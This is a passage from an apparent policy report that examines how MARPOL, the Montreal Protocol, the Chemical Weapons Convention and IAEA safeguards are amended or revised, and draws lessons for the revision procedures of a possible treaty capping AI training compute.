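2. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt it.
3. The committee sets a period of at least ten months for objections.
4. The amendment fails if one-third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months later.

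As an exception to the last step, a party is not bound if it declares that it does not accept the amendment or that it must first expressly approve it. MARPOL therefore combines a collective veto with an individual opt-out. The 1974 SOLAS convention is similar. Its objection period is normally two years, but the committee can shorten it to one.

The procedure has made amendment much faster. IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Most attract little attention. A typical example is *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*, which changed MARPOL's inspection scheme for oil tankers. According to the treaty record, no state objected by the deadline of 1 April 2014, and the amendments entered into force that October.

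Shipowners gain little when their state opts out of a MARPOL amendment, an advantage that an AI treaty may lack. MARPOL treats a state that declines an amendment as a non-party for the purposes of that amendment, and Article 5 requires the other parties to give non-parties' ships no more favourable treatment than their own. A ship flying the objecting state's flag may therefore have to meet the new standard anyway when it calls at a foreign port. An AI treaty could try to copy this by barring the sale of chips to a state that opts out of a cap, or by keeping models trained there out of the other parties' markets. Such measures would be harder to enforce, because people can copy a model across a border much more easily than they can bring a tanker into port unnoticed.

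The timetable would also need to be shorter. MARPOL's minimum periods add up to 22 months, including the six months before adoption. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, capability under a fixed cap would grow in that time as much as if states had raised the cap 68-fold. At threefold a year, the factor would still be more than 7. Tacit acceptance doesn't require such long periods, which give shipowners time to refit vessels. A treaty could give states 60 days to object to a lower cap, although some would then reject it merely to gain time, as happened with the health amendments.

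### The dispute over shipping emissions

For about fifty years, the IMO used tacit acceptance for routine changes, with little controversy. The Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gases from ships, was not routine because it would set an emissions standard for marine fuels and charge ships that missed it. Much of the money would go into a new fund. The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, and planned to adopt it that October as an amendment to MARPOL.

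The October meeting never reached that vote. Riviera reported that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance. Governments that did nothing would then have counted against the framework instead of for it, because it would have entered into force only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, had formally accepted it.

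Article 16 of MARPOL makes tacit acceptance the normal route for amending an annex, but it lets the committee choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority, but the article doesn't specify a majority for choosing the route. That gave opponents a way to stop the framework other than defeating it outright.

The choice between tacit and explicit acceptance also affected whether the framework's deadlines would work. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that the drafters had written fixed dates into the text, starting just after the 16 months that tacit acceptance takes. With explicit acceptance, the framework might have entered into force after some of those dates had passed. A drafter can avoid this by counting deadlines from entry into force.

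The committee was close to voting on the procedure when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to CIMAC (2025), an engine industry body. China and India voted to postpone. Greece and Cyprus, which had supported the framework in April, abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial amendments that the committee had bundled with the framework, including new emission controls in the north-east Atlantic.

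Argus Media reported afterwards that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, still favoured tacit acceptance, which he said had served the organisation very well. BIMCO was reassured that the committee had never decided to use the explicit procedure, and so had set no precedent.

The framework was not adopted the following year either. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that it came through talks in early September 2026 largely intact. A working group in late November ended without an agreed text, although *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) cites a University College London readout saying that most states that spoke still backed the original design. According to *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026), some delegations now argued that compulsory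 payments did not belong in MARPOL's air pollution annex. Article 16 gives that argument some support, because it requires an amendment to an annex to relate to the substance of that annex. The IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that the parties could use MARPOL for this if they chose.

The regular committee meeting ended on 4 December 2026, and the adjourned session did not reconvene. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that Dominguez said forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate carrying out the rules later. Delegates approved only an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The new text would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate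 regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the framework. It would let shipping companies meet their targets by investing in clean projects for a return instead of paying into the fund.

This is only limited evidence against tacit acceptance, which begins after adoption. The framework probably lacked the votes for adoption in October 2025. If all 49 delegations that opposed the adjournment had voted to adopt, and all 57 that supported it had voted against, the framework would have received 46% of the vote, short of the two-thirds it needed. The dispute does suggest that governments will accept silence as consent to a new inspection form more readily than to a new charge on an industry. A lower compute cap could cost AI companies billions of dollars, so it may provoke the same reaction. An AI treaty should at least specify which procedure applies to each annex, so that opponents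 can't reopen that question with every revision.

### Majority votes that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, with no objection period. It calls such a change an adjustment. Under *Article 2* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), the secretariat sends out a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision is "binding on all Parties" and takes effect six months after they receive formal notice, unless it sets another date.

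An adjustment binds even states that miss the meeting or vote against it, because they consented when they ratified the protocol. A state can withdraw from the protocol, but it can't reject a single adjustment while remaining a party.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have used adjustments repeatedly. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists decisions from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. In 2007, for example, the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, and the new schedule took effect the following year.

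At a single meeting in September 1997, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a set of adjustments, which did not need ratification, and an amendment that did. The adjustments entered into force for every party in 1998. The amendment entered into force in 1999, but only for states that had ratified it, and it did not bind every party until 2014. The difference in procedure probably explains much of the gap, since the same governments were dealing with the same problem, although the amendment also contained new kinds of obligation.

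Adjustments have a narrow scope, which helps explain why states accept them. The parties can change the amount and timing of cuts for a listed chemical, but adding a chemical to the list takes an amendment, so HFCs required the Kigali Amendment and a new round of ratifications. An AI treaty could similarly allow an existing compute threshold to be lowered by vote but require ratification for a limit on something new, such as the computation used to run models.

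It is harder to know how well the procedure would work against a determined opponent. The parties appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so they have never forced one on a powerful state. Conditions were also unusually good, because industry could develop substitutes for most of the chemicals and a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. A state outvoted on AI might believe it was giving up a military advantage, and it could leave the treaty or quietly break the rule. The case for a binding vote is still strong where a cap works only if everyone observes it, because no other permanent procedure binds every party so quickly.

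### Temporary orders

Even a binding vote takes months. If a laboratory published a technique that made training a hundred times cheaper, a treaty might need to restrict the technique within days. A drafter could let the director-general issue an order that binds all parties at once and lapses after, say, 90 days unless a body of states confirms it. This option involves the least consent, since each state agrees in advance to obey orders that the director-general may issue without any government taking part.

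Clear precedents are scarce, but the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs comes close. It lets the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs require all parties to apply strict controls to a new substance provisionally while the commission considers whether to list it. However, the commission consists of states, and the controls last until it decides, not for a fixed period.

The health regulations let the WHO act quickly, but not bind states. In an emergency, its director-general can issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel. These expire after three months unless renewed, and governments may ignore them. Even so, officials in the United States, formerly the WHO's largest funder, justified rejecting the 2024 amendments partly by claiming that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns. Experts quoted in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*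 (2025) called the claim "entirely untrue". Since a false claim about such a power helped justify the rejection, negotiators should expect fierce resistance to a treaty that does let an agency bind states.

An agency could also renew a temporary order repeatedly until it was effectively permanent, and a false alarm could halt valuable work. A treaty can reduce both risks by forbidding renewal without a vote and by limiting orders to a pause on specified activities. The case for including the power is that a pause is easy to lift, whereas governments may be unable to recall a dangerous model once others have copied it.

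### Standards that bind nobody

Governments could avoid the need for binding revisions by making the technical rules voluntary. An agency can revise a recommendation whenever its experts agree, without objection periods or ratification, and a state that ignores the new version breaks no law. This works best for standards that benefit whoever follows them, such as a shared format for reporting incidents. It is least effective when a state or company gains by ignoring a standard that others follow, as it would with a compute cap.

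Voluntary rules can still influence states if outsiders act on them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, revises its recommendations against money laundering without a treaty. It also publishes a list of countries with seriously weak controls against money laundering, and banks tend to be warier of business from those countries. Cloud companies and insurers might similarly become warier of anyone who breaks an AI safety standard, but they would need to know who was breaking it.

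A treaty can also make a voluntary standard binding by referring to it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each state's pollution laws for its own ships to be at least as effective as "generally accepted international rules and standards". When those standards change, the states' duty changes too, without an amendment to the convention. An AI treaty that required developers to pass "the agency's current safety tests" would work the same way. Whoever wrote the tests would be making binding rules, even though the clause would look like a modest technical one.

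## The chemical weapons precedent: changing the list of controlled chemicals

The 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can revise most of its annexes through a procedure that binds every party without ratification. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the consolidated text of the treaty, lists three changes made this way by April 2025. The first two, in 1999 and 2005, caused little controversy. The third added nerve agents of the kind used against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia for the attack, and Russia objected to the change, so the case shows how the procedure works when a powerful state resists.

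### A ban by purpose and three lists

Article I of the CWC forbids every party to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article II defines these to include any toxic chemical, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Specialists call this purpose-based definition the general-purpose criterion.

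Under this definition, a chemical can be a weapon without appearing on any list, so the ban also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. Chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, is on none of the convention's lists, but OPCW investigators reported its use as a chemical weapon in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a finding that Russia and Syria dispute, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019).

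Inspectors can't visit every factory that handles poisonous chemicals, so the convention also has an Annex on Chemicals with three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals and facilities states must declare to the OPCW and which ones its inspectors routinely check.

| Schedule | Main criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past use as a weapon or high potential for it, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin |
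| 2 | Significant risk, but no large-scale commercial production | Arsenic trichloride, thiodiglycol |
| 3 | Some risk, with possible large-scale commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

The annex adds that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so using a chemical as a weapon is illegal whether or not it is listed. Adding a chemical to Schedule 1 brings it under the strictest rules on declaration, inspection and transfer.

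### Amending the main text

Article XV has one procedure for amending the treaty's articles and an easier one for changing its annexes. To amend the articles, any party may propose a change, and the director-general circulates it (paragraphs 1 to 3). If at least a third of the parties (65 of 193) tell the director-general within 30 days that they want to consider it, the OPCW holds an amendment conference at least 60 days after the circulation. The amendment is adopted if a majority of all parties (at least 97) vote for it and none votes against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it, and it binds all 193 parties 30 days after the last of those states does.

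Suppose 100 states vote for an amendment under this rule, none vote against it and 93 abstain. Once all 100 have ratified it, the amendment also binds the other 93, although their parliaments never approved it. Any one of the 100 can hold it up indefinitely by not ratifying it, but a state that abstained can't. The consolidated text shows no amendment made this way in the convention's first 28 years.

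### Changing an annex

Paragraphs 4 and 5 contain the easier procedure, whose results the convention calls "changes" to distinguish them from amendments. It is available for most annex provisions if the proposal relates only to "matters of an administrative or technical nature", and it is the only route for the Annex on Chemicals. It has six steps:

1. A party sends a proposal to the director-general, who promptly passes it to the other parties and the executive council.
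2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the director-general evaluates its possible consequences and sends the evaluation to the parties and the council.
3. Within 90 days of the proposal's receipt, the council recommends adoption or rejection. A recommendation needs two-thirds of all council members, or 28 of 41.
4. The parties have 90 days after receiving the recommendation to object. If none of them does, the recommendation becomes final.
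5. If even one party objects, the conference decides at its next session. It seeks consensus first. If that fails, the chair puts off any vote for 24 hours while the parties keep trying, and then a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough.
6. The director-general notifies the parties of an approved change. It takes effect for all of them 180 days later, unless the council has recommended or the conference has chosen a different period.

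The director-general's 60 days fall within the council's 90. An uncontested change that uses all the time allowed therefore takes 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days, plus a few days for sending notices.

The 90 days for objections are the only part of this process that the parties can't shorten. They shortened the rest for the 2005 change, which helped Libya after it gave up its chemical weapons. Libya wanted to turn a former weapons plant at Rabta into a medicine factory, but the convention's deadline for such conversions had passed in April 2003. On 14 October 2004, the council recommended a new paragraph for states that joined the convention late. It was in force by 31 January 2005, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Chemical Weapons Convention Enters into Force* (2005). That was 109 days later, so the change must have taken effect less than three weeks after the objection period ended.

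Germany nearly blocked this, although it did not oppose the plan. The American ambassador to the OPCW reported in a cable, *Approval of Technical Change to Allow Conversion of Rabta Facility* (Javits, 2004), that Germany had warned that the Bundestag might not have time to consider the change over the Christmas holidays. Germany might then have to object simply to gain time. Several governments objected to the 2024 health amendments for the same reason.

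An objection has less effect under the CWC than under the treaties on whaling or pollution from ships. It only moves the decision to the conference. It does not exempt the objecting state, and no number of objections can defeat a change without a vote. A state that loses the vote must comply or leave the convention, which requires 90 days' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests.

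The drafters excluded a few annex provisions from this procedure. The largest group concerns challenge inspections, in which one party demands an inspection of any location in another. The others are the general principles for handling confidential information and the measures that protect secrets at sensitive sites during inspections. Changing any of these takes a full amendment, as changing the articles does, and a single state can defeat it. The provisions are in annexes because they are detailed, but they are hard to change because they determine how much a state must reveal to foreigners. An AI treaty's limits on inspections would also suit an annex that only a full amendment can change.

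The limit to technical matters is fairly loose because the convention doesn't define "technical" and leaves the council and the conference to decide what qualifies. In 2004, for example, the council accepted a proposal that let a state keep a former weapons factory, which many people would call a political question. The criteria for listing a chemical are in the Annex on Chemicals, so the parties could apparently change them through the same simplified procedure they use to change the lists. Criteria meant to limit an agency are therefore better placed in the treaty text.

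### The Salisbury attack and two rival proposals

On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. At the end of June, two people in nearby Amesbury came into contact with the same poison in a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identification. Russia denied involvement in the attack and denied having made such agents.

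Schedule 1 named no Novichoks, though Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020) explains that these governments kept them out of the original negotiations to protect intelligence sources and to avoid advertising a new class of weapon. The OPCW's scientific advisers reviewed the subject again in 2011 but found nothing they could verify. A faster procedure would not have helped, since no state wanted to start it. An AI treaty that lists dangerous training techniques could face the same problem, because developers would learn from the published list which techniques to try.

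At council meetings in April 2018, Guatemala asked whether the incident might call for using Article XV, and Russia suggested that the director-general draft a change. Neither request started the procedure, which requires a proposal from a party. Kelle, a former OPCW official, writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the states calling for action had not fully appreciated this requirement. The director-general asked the scientific advisers for a report, and in early July they recommended considering whether to change the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October.

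Their proposal covered two broad families of Novichoks. A schedule entry can describe a core structure with interchangeable parts, and each of these families had four such parts, each with up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle puts the number of possible chemicals at about 300 billion, even without counting ring-shaped parts and salts. This breadth makes it hard to evade the list by slightly altering a molecule. Russia complained that the proposal would also cover substances of low toxicity.

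Russia submitted its own five-part package on 29 November. The first two parts were narrow versions of the same families and covered only seven chemicals between them. The third was a single Novichok of another type. The fourth consisted of two families of carbamates, nerve agents unrelated to Novichoks that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth was a group of 14 chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

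The two proposals then went through the steps of Article XV side by side:

| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-general's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council decision | 14 January 2019, in favour | 25 February 2019, against |
| Objection | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
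| Conference decision | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Notice to the parties | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The council supported the joint proposal by consensus, exactly 90 days after its submission. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. The Russian package failed because of its fifth element, which the secretariat judged did not meet the Schedule 1 criteria. A Canadian diplomat said Russia had refused to remove that element (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*), while the Russian embassy in the Netherlands blamed "politicized causes".

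The treaty doesn't say what happens if the council can't find 28 votes to recommend either adopting or rejecting a proposal. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) refers only to the "outcome" of the February meeting and to an objection to the note that reported it. The parties sensibly treated that as enough to bring the matter before the conference. In a more hostile dispute, a state could argue that the council's deadlock had ended the procedure. An AI treaty should specify that a proposal goes to the conference if the council makes no recommendation by its deadline.

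Russia objected 85 days after the council's decision, shortly before the objection period ended. On 30 April it offered to merge the two proposals into one, but the three sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia submitted a new version without the fifth element, and the United States and Britain reacted favourably. The conference approved both proposals together by consensus on 27 November.

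Russia probably could not have defeated the joint proposal in a vote. The day after this decision, the same conference passed the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19, with 85% of votes cast in favor, well above two-thirds. Russia and China opposed the budget because it funded the OPCW's power to identify who was responsible for attacks, which it had gained in 2018. If states had divided in a similar way over the nerve agents, Russia's objection could have delayed the listing but not stopped it. Russia dropped one element of its own list and got the rest adopted, while the sponsors got a listing that Russia had publicly accepted and would find harder to disown.

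The agreement also cost industry little, because the scientific advisers had found no commercial use for the Novichok families they reviewed. A lower compute cap, by contrast, would be costly. The case shows that rivals can agree on a technical revision during a bitter dispute, but it gives little evidence of whether they would agree on an expensive one.

No state had to ratify the changes. On the day they were adopted, the director-general confirmed in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) that they would bind all parties 180 days after he sent notice. Kelle says they took effect on 20 June 2020, but the document he cites, the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), gives 7 June, 180 days after the notice of 10 December. Canada's treaty series lists a later date for Canada, 5 February 2021.

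### What caused the delay

The change took effect 826 days after the Salisbury attack, or about two years and three months.

| Period | Days | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack to joint proposal | 226 | No party had made a proposal |
| Proposal to council decision | 90 | Normal timetable |
| Time for objections | 90 | Normal timetable |
| End of that time to notice of approval | 240 | The objections |
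| Notice to entry into force | 180 | Normal timetable |

The objections account for less than a third of the total time. Without them, the joint proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019. More than seven months passed before anyone submitted a proposal, and the normal timetable then took 360 days. A drafter could save time at all three stages, for example by letting the secretariat make proposals and by shortening the 180-day wait.

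States spent most of the 240 days waiting for the conference, which holds a regular session only once a year. They could have met sooner, because Article VIII requires the OPCW to convene a special session within 30 days if the council asks for one, or if one party asks and a third of the parties support it. A session in early May 2019 could have brought the joint proposal into force in early November, seven months before the actual date. But the extra months gave the two sides time to negotiate. Russia did not give up its fifth element until September, so a meeting in May would probably have ended in a vote instead of a consensus.

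Delay would do more harm under a compute cap. The joint proposal took 600 days to enter into force. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, capability under an unrevised cap would grow 44-fold in that time, and at threefold a year it would grow about sixfold. An AI treaty that copied Article XV could add a requirement to hold a special session within 30 days of any objection. It could also let the stricter rule apply provisionally until the conference met, which Article XV does not allow.

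Delay can also help a state avoid scrutiny. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok work had begun. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site under the new listing if the demolition was complete by June 2020. Russia had just finished destroying its declared stockpile and gave that as its reason for closing the centre. Whatever Russia's motive, a long gap between proposing a rule and applying it gives every state time to remove what the rule would have exposed. Under an AI treaty, a state could use such a gap to finish a training run or move its chips.

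### What the listing achieved

From 7 June 2020, states had to notify the OPCW whenever they transferred one of the newly listed chemicals to another party. They also had to declare the facilities that worked with them, apart from laboratories making less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine. The convention sets no deadline for declaring a facility that was already working with a chemical when the chemical was added to the list. The OPCW secretariat's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) settled on 2 October 2020 by analogy with other rules. It also allowed declared facilities to continue their work while they updated their paperwork, though a strict reading might have required a 180-day pause. These choices were sensible, but the secretariat had to make them because the drafters had written no rules for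 the transition. An AI treaty that lowers a compute cap will need such rules for training runs already under way.

The listing led states to declare 84 of the newly added chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024). It did not change whether an attack was legal, because using a Novichok to harm someone had been illegal since the convention entered into force.

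Because of this general ban, a slow procedure is much less risky for the convention than it would be for an AI treaty that relied on a compute cap alone. Every Novichok attack during the 600 days was a violation. If an AI treaty took 600 days to lower its cap, every training run between the new cap and the old one would be lawful in the meantime. A general ban on dangerous AI would help, but inspectors would find it harder to apply than the chemical one, because a large training run usually has several possible innocent explanations and a tonne of nerve agent has almost none.

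The list was also incomplete. Costanzi and Koblentz noted in April 2020 that the third Russian element covered one chemical but not its close relatives. They said the list also left out another Novichok family entirely, along with many toxic carbamates, and urged the parties to add all of these.

That August, a nerve agent poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and the agency found a chemical that was on none of the schedules. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries. It seems to belong to the family that Costanzi and Koblentz had identified as missing four months earlier, so a broader agreement in 2019 might have covered it. Kelle concluded that no list of chemicals will ever be complete, and recommended that the parties reaffirm the general-purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference. Listing whole families reduces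 the problem but also places controls on some harmless substances.

The parties have been slow to change the schedules again. As of April 2025, almost five years after the Navalny poisoning, the convention's consolidated text showed no further changes to them.

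## The nuclear precedent: an agency that revises its own safeguards

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change one list for all 193 of them at a single meeting. Nuclear safeguards have no such list. Each state has its own agreement with the IAEA, and a stricter rule usually applies to a state only when its government accepts it. The IAEA has still tightened its inspections considerably since 1991, partly by using its existing powers more fully and partly by asking states individually to grant it more.

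### Where the agency's authority comes from

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article III obliges every other party to accept safeguards on terms that it negotiates with the IAEA, but doesn't fix how often inspectors visit or what they measure. Findlay (2020) explains in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* that the treaty left the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, to devise the inspection system.

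The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, gives it the power to apply safeguards but does not require any country to admit its inspectors. The agency may apply safeguards when the parties to an arrangement ask it to, and a country can be a member without accepting any. In practice, a country comes under NPT safeguards only when it concludes an agreement with the agency.

To keep these agreements alike, the Board of Governors asked the director-general to negotiate them from a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on this text is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It enters into force when the state notifies the agency that it has met its own constitutional requirements, and it lasts as long as the state remains in the NPT. Iran's parliament ratified the country's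 agreement, which entered into force in May 1974.

Part I of the model contains the main undertakings, and Part II contains the procedures. Amending either part requires the consent of both the agency and the state. They may agree on a simplified procedure for amending Part II if that suits the state.

### Details that can change by letter

Paragraph 39 of the model requires the agency and the state to draw up subsidiary arrangements, which specify how the agreement's procedures will work in practice. The two sides can later change these arrangements "without amendment of the Agreement". According to Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, they usually do so by exchanging letters, and national parliaments do not ratify the result.

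| Where the rule is | Example | Whose consent a change needs |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Duty to accept safeguards | States, by ratification |
| Safeguards agreement | Right to receive design information | The agency and that state |
| Subsidiary arrangements | How early the state must report a new facility | The agency and that state, usually by letter |
| Agency practice | Statistical methods, laboratory analysis | Usually none |

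Under paragraph 42, a state must provide design information for a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it. The agency needs this information early because inspectors have to work out where material will flow and where to measure it, which is easier before the facility is built. The actual deadline is in the subsidiary arrangements. A drafter might handle a compute cap the same way, putting the duty in the treaty and the number in a separate document.

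A few clauses update automatically. The state's measuring systems must match the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality, so the duty changes whenever the standards do. Inspectors may also use "other objective methods" that have proved technically feasible, which lets the agency adopt new techniques without asking for new powers.

On its own, the Board can change very few of the numbers that apply to every state. Among them are the limits on the small amounts of material that a state may have exempted from safeguards, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. The Board may raise these limits for all states uniformly, but the model agreement gives it no power to lower them.

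A state's refusal to change its subsidiary arrangements is not necessarily final. If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" to verify that material has not been diverted to weapons, it can call on the state to act without delay, even during a dispute. Either side can also take most disputes to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding, but they cannot review a finding by the Board that the agency is unable to verify a state's material.

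### What the Board could do after Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given far wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. *Treaty Verification Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial by the American non-profit NTI, lists two further shocks from the same period: South Africa disclosed that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and North Korea failed to give timely and accurate declarations.

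The model agreement was stronger than the Iraqi case suggested, because it covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. But routine inspections concentrated on declared material at agreed points, so a government that hid a whole plant ran little risk of being caught. The Board could partly correct this by using the existing text more aggressively.

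In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections. Paragraph 73 allows one when the agency considers the information from a state inadequate, and it can extend to places that routine inspections don't cover. The Board was interpreting a power that states had already granted, so it needed no new signatures.

A year later the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get in. The agency has rarely used special inspections since, probably because demanding one amounts to a public accusation. A legal right to inspect is less useful than it appears if the agency can use it only by starting a crisis.

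Environmental sampling caused less trouble. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories check the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can remain for years after nuclear work has stopped. In 1995 the Board supported using this technique wherever inspectors already had access. The clause on "other objective methods" gave it a good legal basis, since sampling added a new method without expanding inspectors' access. Uranium particles later became central to the agency's investigation of undeclared sites in Iran.

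The third change, to the deadline for design information, went further. The original deadline, in a provision called Code 3.1, was normally 180 days before a facility was due to receive nuclear material, so a state could build almost an entire enrichment plant before reporting it. In 1992 the Board adopted a modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build it or authorises construction, whichever comes first.

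This was a new obligation, so the Board could only change the standard text and ask each government to accept it. Acceptance was easier because no parliament had to vote, but a government could still refuse. The stricter rule would have been especially useful in Iran, which did not accept it until February 2003, eleven years after the Board changed the text. Iran appears to have been the last state with significant nuclear activities to do so, and by then the secret enrichment plant it was building at Natanz had already come to light.

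### What needed each state's consent

Some gaps were too large to close by interpretation or by letter. For example, the 1972 model exempts mining and ore processing from safeguards and gives inspectors no routine right to visit a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but holds no nuclear material. The Board therefore approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, generally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'.

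Each state concludes its own protocol and decides whether to bring it into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows how widely the time this takes has varied. Australia signed in September 1997, and its protocol entered into force 80 days later. Armenia signed in the same month, but its protocol did not enter into force until 2004. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, Algeria signed it in 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

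On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily on some of their facilities, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept them on particular items. The other 183 states had comprehensive agreements, and 138 of them also had an additional protocol in force. The remaining 45, about a quarter of the states the model protocol was chiefly meant for, still had none in force 28 years after the Board approved the model.

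The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four states that did not have even the basic comprehensive safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. None has a significant nuclear industry, so the gap has little practical effect.

The agency concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if the state has the protocol. For 2024, it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that then had both instruments, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). For 61 of the others, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

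Brazil, which enriches uranium, is among the states that have declined to conclude an additional protocol. Its governments have argued that countries without nuclear weapons already carry enough of the burden while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. When new rules require separate consent, such a state can legitimately hold out for something in return. Other states can respond by setting conditions. Australia, for example, sells uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they have an additional protocol. Countries that make advanced AI chips could similarly require buyers to accept the newest inspection rules, although this would work only while buyers had no other supplier.

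The model protocol also contains a power much closer to the chemical procedure. One annex lists the manufacturing activities that states must report, and another lists the equipment whose export they must report. Under Article 16, the Board can amend either list on the advice of an expert working group, and the amendment takes effect four months later. A state that has accepted the protocol has no right to object or opt out, even if it has no seat on the Board.

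The 35-member Board has a rare power to change reporting duties for well over a hundred states. It appears never to have used this power, although nuclear suppliers have updated their own export lists many times since 1997. States will sometimes delegate this much authority over technical lists, as this case shows, but without a known use of the power, it is unclear whether they would tolerate a revision that a minority strongly opposed.

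### The small quantities protocol

Most countries have little or no nuclear material, so full safeguards would burden them with paperwork for no benefit. The agency therefore offers a small quantities protocol, which it standardised in 1974, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The original version suspended most of Part II for states that had less than set amounts of nuclear material and none in a facility. These states did not have to file an initial inventory, and the agency could not use ordinary inspections to check that they qualified.

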